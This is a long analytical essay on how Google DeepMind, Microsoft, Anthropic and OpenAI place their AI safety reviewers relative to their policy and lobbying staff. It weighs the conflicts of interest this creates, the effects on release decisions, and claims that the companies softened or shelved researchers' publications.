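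The division of labour made sense. Researchers who study why a model picks up stereotypes from its training data need to be near the engineers who choose the data, while reviewers who check whether a finished app gives reckless medical advice can do much of that work elsewhere. But the move also increased the self-review threat, because it put the researchers in the organisation that had to finish Gemini.

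### The 2026 transfer

In August 2026 Google reorganised DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the lab, stepped down as its chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced him and now reports directly to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Zhao Ying of Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, drew on Bloomberg's reporting and described the changes as a further step in absorbing DeepMind into Google's business. The newest flagship Gemini model was months behind its planned June release, and Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, was leaving to start a company with several senior researchers. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described a lab under strain.

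Later that month Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's AI responsibility team would join global affairs. According to a summary in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, her report drew on an internal email and staff discussions on message boards. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) put the team at roughly 90 people. None of these accounts gives the number who had come from Google Research in 2024.

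Some of the team's members test whether Google's models could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Others study how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects on users.

Lobbying probably poses a greater threat to the chatbot studies. Few executives would want to argue that a usable recipe for nerve gas is acceptable, even if it would help them influence a bill in Congress. A study of emotional dependence is likely to give mixed results, with some users apparently better off and others worse, which leaves more room for pressure. Because Walker is also Google's chief legal officer, a finding that a chatbot harms people may now go to the executive who would have to defend Google against those people in court.

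Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what Gemini's developers were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). They feared that this would make it harder to ask the right research questions. DIGITIMES also reported a concern that the team would be less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. Some members asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

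An invented case illustrates the worry about access. In March, Gemini's developers decide to let the chatbot bring up things that a user confided weeks earlier. A researcher who hears about this in March can recruit volunteers and follow them for three months before a June release, but one who hears in late May can run only a short study, which may end before people become dependent on the chatbot. Nobody hid the decision from the second researcher, who heard late because they weren't there when it was made.

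The objection about independence is harder to assess. The team was hardly independent at DeepMind, where it tested models that its own lab wanted to release. The move would reduce the self-review threat and increase the advocacy threat, and the staff who objected evidently preferred the risk they already had. Their view deserves some weight because they know both workplaces better than any outsider does. But they also had reasons to stay that were unrelated to lobbying. A research lab offers scientists a reputation and like-minded colleagues that they wouldn't find in a policy division, so they might have objected just as strongly to joining a department that does no lobbying, such as finance.

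The refused transfers are ambiguous too. A company that moves a whole team will often refuse individual exceptions, because otherwise the best-connected people stay behind and the team breaks up. But a reviewer who can't transfer during a dispute with a manager must give in or resign. Neither Shopifreaks nor Blueprint for Free Speech reported how many people asked to transfer.

Google denied that the reshuffle would affect its safety programmes. It said many teams across the company worked on AI safety, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would make those teams better able to inform the safety of its models and products.

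### Why the reasons for 2024 and 2026 conflict

In 2024 Google moved its researchers closer to the people who build models, but in 2026 it moved a DeepMind team away from those people and closer to other reviewers. Both aims are sensible, though they conflict, and Google did not explain in its statement why being close to other reviewers had become more important.

The 2026 reason has some merit. If one team tests the underlying model and another, in a different division, tests the finished app, each may assume the other has covered a danger. The model's testers might let a weakness pass because they expect the app to have a filter, while the app's testers might build a weak filter because they believe the model is safe. Putting both teams in one division makes that mistake easier to catch. But the same reason would have made sense in 2024, when Google chose to send the two groups to different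 divisions.

A change of priorities at DeepMind might explain the reversal better. Zhao reported that the lab would focus its research resources more closely on Gemini, which could leave less room for a team whose job includes finding fault with it. Google may also have wanted its reviewers in one division, since global affairs already held most of the old central review team. Walker's division may have wanted more control over findings that could embarrass the company. The public evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and more than one could be true.

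The 2026 move put Google's reviewers and lobbyists in the same division, a looser arrangement than Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. No public account shows the two groups answering to the same immediate manager. Global affairs is large and varied enough that the 90 could work under a scientist who rarely speaks to a lobbyist. If so, much would depend on how well that scientist could protect them from the executives above.

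### DeepMind's own policy staff

DeepMind has its own policy staff, and some of them work under the same executive as its safety staff. According to *Tom Lue*, a short Stanford biography, Lue is the lab's vice-president of frontier AI global affairs ("frontier" means the most capable models) and oversees its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams. He was previously DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, and earlier advised the White House as a government lawyer.

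So a safety specialist at DeepMind could share an executive with lobbyists without leaving the lab, which means the 2026 transfer was not a move from pure science to politics. Lue's remit doesn't show how much influence policy staff had over testing, because the people who write the rules for handling dangerous models may be separate from those who run the tests. But it suggests that Google finds it natural to group law, policy and safety together, as Microsoft and Anthropic have done in their own ways.

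The staff's complaint about access still holds after this comparison. Lue's teams are at least in the same organisation as the engineers who build Gemini, whereas a reviewer in global affairs has to get the same information from another division, whose engineers have their own deadlines and less reason to answer quickly.

### What Google has asked governments for

The pressure a policy division puts on reviewers depends partly on its goals. Google has long accepted that governments should regulate AI. In its 2022 report, it repeated Pichai's line that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well". It wanted laws to reduce the risks to people without "unduly stifling innovation", and it favoured a "holistic" approach that would keep new rules from hindering competition. Walker took a similar position in his 2024 paper on regulation.

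In 2022, Google argued for restrained regulation in the same report that described its ethics reviews. This is not dishonest, and a company that wants to influence the rules should explain how it behaves. But the combination also gives Google a reason to choose examples that reflect well on it. The report's first case study was an image generator that Google had decided not to release.

Google still presents responsible AI and AI policy together. Its web page *Our views on AI Policy*, which sets out what it wants from governments, features its Responsible AI Progress Report of February 2026. Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development* summarised that report as describing several layers of oversight that cover an AI system from research to use.

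Google has also told the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that it runs "early warning" tests to see how close a model is to an ability that would call for stronger protection, and that it tries to keep a safety buffer below that level. It said it "may" use outside evaluators if it needs their expertise for another opinion on how close a model is, which leaves the choice with the company. Someone on the transferred team who wanted outsiders to examine a model might now have to persuade a division that has been assuring governments that the internal tests are good.

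In July 2026, Hassabis went further and proposed that the AI industry regulate itself through a US-led body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. Zhao reported that Hassabis had discussed the idea with politicians in several countries. The proposal was Hassabis's own, and Google may not have adopted it as a company position.

Self-regulation would presumably rely heavily on evidence from companies' own reviewers, so their reputation for independence would matter a lot to Google's lobbyists. This could help the reviewers, because a lobbyist who wants governments to trust internal testing has a good reason to keep it trustworthy. But that lobbyist would have just as much reason to dread a bad result shortly before a vote. The reputation probably matters more over several years than any single vote, but lobbyists have to deal with immediate problems first.

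### Release decisions and the reviewers' place

No published account appears to trace a release decision at Google to its reviewers' place in the company. Google's image generators come closest to a test, because the company described its reviewers' decisions about them both in the year it moved Responsible Innovation to the compliance office and in the year after.

By 2022, Google had built two models that generate images from text, Parti and Imagen. AI Principles reviewers saw that letting people generate pictures of humans could lead to deepfakes, violent images, pornography and harmful stereotypes. Google therefore blocked pictures of people, even in early tests among its own staff. The testers were disappointed, particularly because rival models had no such block. Researchers then generated 20,000 faces to test whether existing software could recognise a photorealistic face in a generated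 image. It could, so Google began to allow people in the pictures as long as no face looked real.

That dealt with one danger but not with stereotypes. Google's assessments suggested that Imagen tended to generate images of people with lighter skin and to portray professions according to Western gender stereotypes. The company decided not to release it to the public without further safeguards.

A year later, the reviewers and their colleagues reconsidered photorealistic images of people. This time they weighed the risks of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits to small businesses and creators, who could make high-quality material cheaply. They agreed to make the technology available with strict testing, filters and other limits.

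Google became more permissive after the reviewers moved to the compliance office, but competition is a more obvious explanation than the move. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported in April 2023 that workers believed Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up. The filters may also have improved. Reviewers anywhere in the company would have faced much more impatient managers in 2023 than in 2022, and nobody has published a draft or memo that shows a policy executive changing a review's outcome.

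Keeping researchers near the builders does not guarantee openness either, as a later dispute shows. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing DeepMind of violating international pledges on safe development. The signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, warned of "a dangerous precedent", according to TIME's report, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*.

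The model came out almost a year after Google announced that its responsible-AI researchers would join DeepMind. The parliamentarians complained about what Google had published, not about the quality of its tests, and their letter doesn't show that any reviewer objected to the release. It does suggest one way policy staff could have helped. Because they have to face ministers after a company breaks a promise, they might have insisted on publishing the details on time, but they might equally have spent the week preparing an explanation for the delay.

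The 2026 transfer is too recent to have produced much evidence. Gemini's delay that summer doesn't show the transfer's effects, because it came before the move, and Zhao discussed it as a setback in the race with OpenAI and Anthropic, not as the result of a safety review. Staff may also find it hard to speak publicly about what has happened since. In November 2026, Wilkins reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that DeepMind employees in London were increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on what they could say in public.

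## Why did Microsoft and Anthropic put review and policy work together?

Microsoft and Anthropic have explained their reasons better than Google, which has said little about why its AI reviewers belong in the division that lobbies. Microsoft's president wanted the staff who write its AI rules to work beside the staff who prepare for new laws. Anthropic's head of policy wanted tests that could guide the company and inform public debate. Both aims are respectable, and anyone who thinks reviewers and lobbyists should work apart has to show how else a company could achieve them.

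### Microsoft prepares for new laws, 2021

In June 2021 Microsoft expected governments to pass many technology laws within a few years. Its president, Brad Smith (2021), told the staff of Corporate, External and Legal Affairs that their division would have its biggest reorganisation in 20 years. He moved the responsible AI team from a group that also worked on broadband access and the environment to Privacy and Regulatory Affairs, which also included the teams for digital safety and accessibility compliance, under the chief privacy officer, Julie Brill. Smith wanted Microsoft to be able to comply fully with a new law on the day it took effect.

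Smith also wrote that Microsoft would be "more focused on adapting to regulation than fighting against it", a lesson he drew from two decades of antitrust rules on products like Windows. He still expected to disagree with parts of some proposals, but a company with that attitude puts less pressure on its reviewers than one that tries to defeat every bill.

Under Smith, the reviewers and the lobbyists had separate reporting lines that met only at the top of the division. The heads of government affairs for the United States, Europe and the United Nations continued to report directly to him.

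But the Office of Responsible AI also does its own policy work. In an online course on AI governance, Microsoft lists the Office's four functions as writing internal rules, helping staff and customers follow them, reviewing sensitive cases, and helping to "shape new laws, norms, and standards". In 2025, Microsoft advertised for a policy strategist in the Office and classified the job as government affairs. The strategist would report to the manager of the Office's public policy team, so policy staff and case reviewers apparently have different immediate managers. The job included sharing in public debate what the Office had learned from writing its own rules, and reporting back on upcoming regulation. The advert doesn't mention any say in individual cases.

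Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, is involved in both kinds of work. She wrote the foreword to the 2026 report on the company's reviews. She also writes for Microsoft's policy blog, where in September 2024 she and Smith published a post on the global governance of AI.

### How a sensitive case moves through the company

A case usually starts with the people building the product. Microsoft expects every employee to report sensitive uses of AI, and champions in its product groups help colleagues recognise these uses. Senior managers in each group nominate the champions, who do this work on top of a full-time job. According to the course, champions should focus on "informing decision-makers, instead of policing".

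Microsoft described three categories of AI use in a filing for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, under which companies explain how they manage AI risks. The Office of Responsible AI defines "restricted" uses, which carry set limits on building or deploying a system. Staff must notify the Office of any "sensitive" use, which then gets extra scrutiny. "Unsupported" uses are foreseeable ones that Microsoft did not design or test the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid.

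When a sensitive case arrives, the Office's reviewers work out the risks with the product team. Microsoft describes this process for Copilot Health, a chatbot to which users can give their medical records and data from wearable devices. Two concerns were that the chatbot would rely on poor sources and that it would answer without knowing enough. For example, a user who asks about mild calf pain may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight, which could change the advice completely. The product team made the chatbot ask follow-up questions and favour sources that met a published standard of credibility. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries helped to evaluate it. In May 2026 Microsoft opened it to selected adults in the United States.

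The Office can ask the Aether Committee (AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research) for advice on difficult questions. Aether has six working groups of specialists and cannot decide cases, but Microsoft says what the groups learn is important when it declines or limits a sensitive use. The company's senior leadership team makes the final decision on the most sensitive, novel and significant matters. Smith belongs to that team, so Microsoft's most prominent advocate helps decide its hardest cases regardless of how the company organizes its more junior staff.

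The Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in the year to June 2026. In that year, more than 30% of cases involved AI agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% involved systems Microsoft was building for a particular customer. About a fifth of those custom systems were for healthcare and the life sciences.

Cases also lead to new rules. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) credits the team with "incubating new internal policies and guidelines" by comparing cases and consulting researchers. In 2025 the Office started a separate programme for abilities that its formal rules might not yet cover, such as a chatbot's long-term memory of its users. So the people who see the hard cases help to write the internal rules. They also work alongside people who try to influence the law, who are well placed to learn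 from them what goes wrong with AI.

### The team that stayed with the engineers

Microsoft once had another ethics team, Ethics and Society, inside its AI organisation. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its peak in 2020. The team helped product teams apply the Office's principles. One former employee recalled colleagues who had read the principles but couldn't tell what they meant for their own work.

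In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, the vice-president in charge, told the team that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When one employee asked him to reconsider, he refused, but he assured the members that the team was "evolving" and would not disappear. In March 2023 he told those who remained that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

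Platformer also obtained a memo the team wrote about Bing Image Creator. A prompt that gave only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for an artist's work that would appear when someone searched for their name. Employees said the company did neither. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

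In *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, Meyer (2023) treated the closure of the Ethics and Society team as bad news for AI ethics in general. The closure also supports the case for putting reviewers in a policy or legal division. Ethics and Society worked close to the engineers, as many critics of co-location would like, but this did not protect it when its managers wanted to move faster. The Office of Responsible AI, in the legal and policy division, survived.

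The Office may have survived for other reasons. It ran a process for the whole company, while Ethics and Society advised on products, and Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people at the time. The Office's usefulness to the lobbyists may also have helped, since abolishing the reviewers would embarrass a company that had told governments about its review process. But that wouldn't necessarily stop the company from overruling a verdict it disliked.

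The reviewers were worried about artists' livelihoods, but in the memo they warned of "negative PR to Microsoft" and damage to the brand. As far as Platformer reported, they had no policy executive above them, but they still described a harm to other people as a harm to the company's reputation. Reviewers who want busy executives to listen will often do that, wherever they sit in the company.

### Anthropic's red team in the policy division

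Microsoft's policy staff and reviewers belonged to the same office. Anthropic went further in 2025, when its Frontier Red Team was part of the policy division and had explicit orders to publicise its findings. Jack Clark, who ran the division, told Goldman that the team produced evidence to guide both the company's decisions and public debate.

Logan Graham helped found the team in 2022 and leads it. He had spent two years advising Britain's prime minister on science and technology. He told Goldman that he knew of no other team whose job was finding these risks as fast as possible "and telling the world about them".

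The red team's results also matter inside Anthropic. Under its responsible scaling policy, they can trigger stricter safeguards as the company's models approach certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards before it was certain they were needed, calling the decision "precautionary and provisional". A policy chief who wanted a quiet launch could have argued that the company should wait for firmer evidence. Nothing in Goldman's account suggests that Clark did, and he had a reason not to, since he had been publicly telling governments that AI was quickly becoming dangerous.

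Goldman's outside experts had mixed views. Jen Weedon of Columbia thought the placement showed that Anthropic saw catastrophic risks as political, reputational and regulatory problems as well as technical ones. She expected it to give the company leverage in Washington, but said it also showed "how security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department official, was more approving. In her experience, companies that put safety at the centre of their strategy help shape the rules, which affects who gets the most valuable government work.

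Anthropic's nuclear work shows why these motives are hard to separate. The company worked with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons security to test whether its models would reveal sensitive nuclear information, and found that they did not. The two then built a tool to flag worrying conversations about nuclear technology. This is useful safety work that few companies could do without the government's help, and it also introduces Anthropic to officials whose trust is worth a lot of money.

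Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, proposed judging Anthropic's seriousness by whether it would give up commercial advantage when its policy team raised "legitimate national security concerns", and said nobody could yet know. Lin evidently expected objections to come from the policy division, whereas critics of co-location more often expect the division to tone them down. Lin was probably closer to the truth about Anthropic in 2025, because the division was telling governments that AI was risky.

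Anthropic passed Lin's test in a small way when it delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days, and in a bigger way when it withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026. But the red team had left the policy division by then, so these decisions are poor evidence that putting the team there made Anthropic more careful.

The team's members may also have influenced its findings more than its manager did. Graham said that people who choose to join the team are probably more "AGI-pilled" than most, meaning more convinced that AI models will keep improving. Someone who believes that may look harder for new dangers, and perhaps less hard for the ordinary failures of a mediocre chatbot, whoever manages the team.

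### Better-informed lobbying

The best argument for combining the two functions is that lobbyists will otherwise ask for bad laws. A lobbyist who has never watched a reviewer test an AI agent may demand a safeguard that doesn't work, or oppose one that is inexpensive and effective.

*AI Safety Can't Wait*, a policy paper Microsoft published in December 2026, shows what an informed position can look like. Microsoft wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also wants every AI agent to have its own identity, an accountable owner, and permissions limited to its task. For the riskiest systems, it proposes an emergency brake that works from outside the AI. Microsoft's reviewers had dealt with well over 100 cases involving agents or similar features in the year to June, so the company had good reason to know where agents go wrong.

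The paper also weakens a simple version of the argument against putting review and policy work together. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Smith publicly called on the United States to require safety testing. If working near lobbyists made a company's experts play down danger, its lobbyists should be asking for lighter rules.

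However, Microsoft has a commercial interest in some of these proposals. Since April 2026 it has offered customers Entra Agent ID, a system that gives each AI agent an identity and controls what it may do. A law requiring such identities would presumably bring in customers. The paper also presents Microsoft's own safety work alongside its proposals, and advises governments to build on practices that industry has already developed. If they do, a rule that the Office of Responsible AI wrote for Microsoft's engineers could become the starting point for a rule that binds Microsoft's competitors.

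Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accused Microsoft of double standards and suggested that it was trying to hold back smaller rivals. Both complaints could be fair, because a large company may not yet meet the standard it proposes but could do so at a much lower cost than a start-up.

A proposal can be both profitable and wise. To judge this one, a legislator would want to know whether agents with their own identities and limited permissions misbehaved less often in Microsoft's reviews than other agents did, and by how much. The Office is very well placed to make this comparison. But if the difference turned out to be small, a policy team that had already chosen its position would have less reason to want the comparison published.

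Having reviewers and policy staff share an office can also lend a reviewer's authority to arguments that have little to do with review. In July 2026, Euronews' *How Microsoft believes AI sovereignty can bridge the global divide* quoted the company's "AI responsibility chief" as saying that AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it depends on, "doesn't mean doing it alone". The claim may be right, but it would sound like a sales pitch if it came from the head of sales, because Microsoft sells cloud computing around the world and would like governments to believe it.

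Lobbyists can learn from reviewers without sharing a manager with them, by reading the case files, attending briefings and asking questions. But people in other divisions tend to hear later and in less detail, as Google's reviewers feared when they learned that they would be leaving DeepMind. The argument therefore supports close and regular contact much more than it supports letting one person set the goals of both groups.

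### A powerful boss

Reviewers need someone senior to listen to them, and policy divisions often have powerful leaders. Smith and Scott lead Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, which holds quarterly oversight meetings with vice-presidents from across the business. The responsible AI programme's leaders also meet regularly with the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Anthropic's red team reported to one of the company's founders.

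Policy executives have to answer to ministers and senators when something goes wrong, so they plausibly have a reason to support reviewers. A reviewer with a powerful executive's support may achieve more than an independent reviewer who is ignored.

The contrast between Microsoft's two ethics teams supports this argument, though two teams in one company are weak evidence. Seniority can also work against reviewers, because direct access to executives helps only if those executives are willing to slow down. According to Montgomery, Scott was one of the two executives who wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers so quickly, and he now helps lead the council that oversees responsible AI.

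Reviewers could also have a powerful backer who doesn't lobby. In 2025 Anthropic kept most of its other safety teams under its technical leadership, which had plenty of power in the company. But technical leaders want their models released, so reviewers who reported to them would face a different conflict of interest. An executive who neither builds nor lobbies would avoid both conflicts, but might not have enough power to help the reviewers.

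### Rules that anticipate the law

Smith's own argument in 2021 was that engineers need time to prepare for a new law, because they can't rebuild a product in the week before it takes effect. If the law will require records of everything an AI agent did, they need to know when they design the agent, perhaps a year or two earlier. A rule-writer who follows legislation can add the requirement to the company's internal standard before the legislature finishes work on the bill.

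More than 80 Microsoft employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the company's Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for its AI products. The company checked the new version against more than 100 laws and proposals. When California required developers to publish summaries of the data they use to train AI, Microsoft had its summaries ready before the law took effect.

Some staff know both technology and policy, and splitting their jobs in two would make little sense. The University of Washington Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026) profiles Steph Ballard, Microsoft's director of responsible AI practice. Ballard helps set baseline requirements for teams that build AI and studies new regulations around the world. She says her training taught her "how to translate between technology and policy".

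But the profile describes Ballard's work as understanding the law, while lobbyists try to change it. A company that wants its rules to anticipate new laws needs people who read bills carefully, but it has less need for them to work alongside colleagues who are trying to amend those bills. A lobbyist may have a better idea of which bills will pass, but could share that in a short email. Smith's 2021 design reflected this difference by putting responsible AI with privacy and regulatory compliance and leaving the three government affairs teams where they were.

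Information also travels the other way. Microsoft's advert asked the policy strategist to work with engineers on the likely effects of "different policy positions and regulatory proposals". Their findings could stop a legislature from passing an unworkable rule. The company could also use them to learn which sensible rules would cost it the most, and so which to oppose first. Because the same conversation would serve both purposes, the people in it might not know which one they were serving.

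### A mandate to publish

In 2025 Anthropic's policy division told its red team to publish its findings, whereas critics of putting review and policy work together often worry that a policy executive will bury bad news. A company can't easily disown findings it has published, and other developers can learn from them.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026), the team later used Claude to search the Firefox web browser's code for weaknesses, then tested whether Claude could work out by itself how to exploit them. Such work can produce uncomfortable findings, since most companies would hesitate to advertise that their product might be able to break into people's browsers.

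Anthropic has more reason than most to do so, because it can use a result like this both to warn senators that AI needs oversight and to show software companies that Claude is very good at finding bugs. Clark told Goldman that he expected the team's work to lead to "a far larger market for AI systems", though he said safety was the main purpose.

A finding that Anthropic had been careless, for example that one of its own filters hardly worked, would serve neither purpose. A mandate to publish protects reviewers properly only if it also covers such findings. Leicht worries that officials will discount alarming results from Anthropic because the company benefits from alarm. That worry also applies most strongly to the dramatic findings that are easiest to publish.

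A company can also publish its findings without publishing the tests behind them. Clark based Anthropic's forecast of very powerful AI partly on tests that he called "impossible to game", because nobody had ever put them online. Keeping the tests secret is sensible, since a model might otherwise see the answers during training. But outsiders couldn't fully check the evidence for the forecast Anthropic gave the White House, and the executive who vouched for that evidence was also responsible for the company's lobbying. Showing the tests to independent experts in confidence would have been a good compromise.

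Someone also has to decide what is too dangerous to release. Graham said the team had "worked out a bunch of kinks" about what was sensitive and who should handle it. Outsiders had no way of knowing whether Clark kept those decisions separate from his lobbying.

### Anthropic gives its lobbyists a different head

On 11 March 2026, about six months after Goldman's article, Anthropic changed the arrangement by creating the Anthropic Institute under Clark, who became head of public benefit. The institute took in the red team, a team that studies how people use AI, and another that studies AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the staff at around 30. Public policy went to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's former head of external affairs, who had once worked at the White House National Security Council.

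Anthropic said in its announcement that the Institute would report "candidly" on what the company was learning about its technology. Public Policy would work on subjects where Anthropic already had "defined priorities and perspectives", such as export controls, energy prices and model safety. Anthropic wrote about growth, including plans for its first office in Washington, and did not present the change as a remedy for a conflict of interest.

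The change does separate model testing from lobbying in ways that matter. Heck, whose performance presumably depends on what happens in legislatures, no longer manages the people who test the models. A red-team researcher with an inconvenient result can take it to a manager who isn't running a lobbying campaign. If an official asks whether the lobbyists control the research, Anthropic has a better answer than it had in 2025.

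The red team still answers to Clark, who led policy at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he co-founded, and he will have kept his political views when his title changed. The Institute also has a public mission, and when it began it was hiring analysts who would help to "broadcast our work to the world". Anthropic expected the Institute's research to influence how the whole company acts. Heck's subjects also include model safety, so her staff will want the red team's evidence as much as Clark's did.

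Anthropic also did not say who Clark reports to, who can delay or stop a publication, or whether the red team's tests still help decide which safeguards a model needs. These details would show how independent the Institute is. The separation is mostly nominal if Heck can hold up a paper until after a vote, but real, at least for publications, if Clark can publish without asking her.

Even so, the change weakens the argument for a shared division. The red team kept its powerful boss and its mandate to publish, and Heck's lobbyists can still learn from its findings. Anthropic apparently expected to keep most of the benefits of a shared division after giving the lobbyists a different manager. It may have been wrong, and the arrangement may work better under Clark, who has spent years in policy, than it would under a successor who had spent a career in a laboratory.

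Microsoft could try something similar with little disruption. It already classifies the Office's policy strategist as a government affairs employee, so it could move the Office's public policy team to government affairs and leave the Sensitive Uses team where it is. The strategists could still read case reports and talk to reviewers every week. Both groups would still ultimately report to Smith, but the head of the Office would no longer be responsible for both judging the company's products and promoting its positions.

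## Has the policy side limited what company researchers could publish?

In 2020 Google gave its policy staff a formal role in reviewing research before publication. By late 2025 OpenAI had gone further and put its economists under its head of global affairs. At both companies, researchers complained that their employer was softening or shelving work that made AI look bad.

The evidence about Google is stronger than the evidence about OpenAI. Journalists who investigated Google read internal webpages, correspondence and a draft paper. Most of the allegations about OpenAI come from people who would not give their names.

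### Google's list of sensitive topics

In 2020, Google added a "sensitive topics" review to its existing checks of scientists' papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), by Reuters journalists Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin in Insurance Journal, describes the policy. On internal webpages, Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects. Three employees said the policy began in June.

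The list covered dozens of subjects. It included analysing faces or sentiment, sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation, and studying Google's own services for bias. It also included the oil industry, insurance, telecoms, home security, self-driving vehicles, location data, COVID-19, religion, China, Iran, Israel, and systems that recommend or personalise web content.

Google explained that "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". For some of these subjects that is plainly right. Software that guesses people's politics from their faces could do harm however carefully its inventors describe it, and they should discuss that risk before they build it. With the oil industry and insurance, the risk seems to be more that a careless paper could annoy a customer. Looking for bias in Google's own services is close to internal ethics review,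 and a scientist who wanted to do it was supposed to talk to the public relations team first.

Dave and Dastin found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. The best documented case involves a paper on recommendation systems. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and added, "This doesn’t mean we should hide from the real challenges". The authors then removed every reference to Google's products, including YouTube. A draft had raised "concerns" that these systems can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation, but the published version says they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". It also does not credit Google's researchers, and the journalists could not find out why.

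The evidence for a second change comes from one unnamed source, who said that company reviewers had asked researchers writing about foreign languages to soften their paper's reference to Google Translate's mistakes. In the published paper, the researchers wrote that they had used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that part of their method was to "review and fix inaccurate translations". An attentive reader could still infer that the inaccurate translations came from Google Translate.

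Another paper showed that AI can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. According to a person familiar with the matter, a draft described how this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. The authors removed those passages, but Google let them publish the finding.

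Almost any company's lawyers would have asked for that last change, since few employers let staff write that a product may be illegal. The recommendation paper is more troubling because the edits affected what readers would learn about the technology, although a few phrases from a long paper can mislead. Insurance Journal did not identify the person who asked for changes in either of the first two cases as a member of the policy staff. The procedure gave policy staff a say and some papers became milder, but it is an inference that the policy staff's say made them milder.

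No one outside Google knows how common such edits were, either. Jeff Dean, then a senior vice-president, said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Three edited papers are a small share of that, but the consultation was meant to come before the research, so a count of edited papers would miss any study that a scientist dropped after talking to a lawyer.

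Four staff researchers told the journalists they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of possible harms. One of them, senior scientist Margaret Mitchell, said on the record that it would be "a serious problem of censorship" if Google stopped qualified researchers from publishing for reasons unrelated to "high-quality peer review". Google declined to comment on the story.

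### Timnit Gebru's paper

Mitchell led a 12-person AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru, who left Google that December. In her research, Gebru argued that AI that mimics human language could disadvantage marginalised groups. She says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish the research. Google says it accepted her resignation and brought her departure date forward.

Dave and Dastin could not determine whether her paper had gone through the new procedure, so her exit can't be confidently attributed to it. The executive who publicly criticised the paper, Dean, was an engineer. He said it dwelt on potential harms without discussing the work under way to address them. A lobbyist or a scientific editor might have made the same objection, and a research executive who finds a paper too gloomy can hold it back without a policy colleague's help.

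Dean also said that Google was improving its paper reviews, because "too many checks and balances can become cumbersome". Researchers would probably welcome the lighter process he promised, but that promise leaves open whether policy staff should take part. Google put its responsible-AI researchers under Marian Croak the following year, which did not in itself settle the question.

### OpenAI's economists get a new boss

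Until October 2024, OpenAI had a team called AGI Readiness, which studied how to prepare for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most kinds of work. Its head, Miles Brundage, then left. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he described his job as advising the company's executives and board. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team and moving its staff to other teams.

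The team's economists joined Ronnie Chatterji, whom OpenAI had just appointed as its first chief economist. The company filed the announcement of his appointment under "Global Affairs" (OpenAI, 2024). His job was to lead research on AI's economic effects and to "make sure its benefits are widely distributed", which is closer to a policy goal than a research task.

By late 2025 Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to a WIRED investigation summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane had worked for President Bill Clinton and later for Airbnb and Coinbase, and has a reputation as an expert in damage control.

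Brundage had complained about limits on publishing before the economists came under new leadership. He wrote that OpenAI was so high-profile, and people reviewed its output from so many angles, that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics" he cared about. This suggests that the company had become cautious even about a team that advised its executives and board. But Lehane had joined six months earlier, so the timing doesn't rule out his influence.

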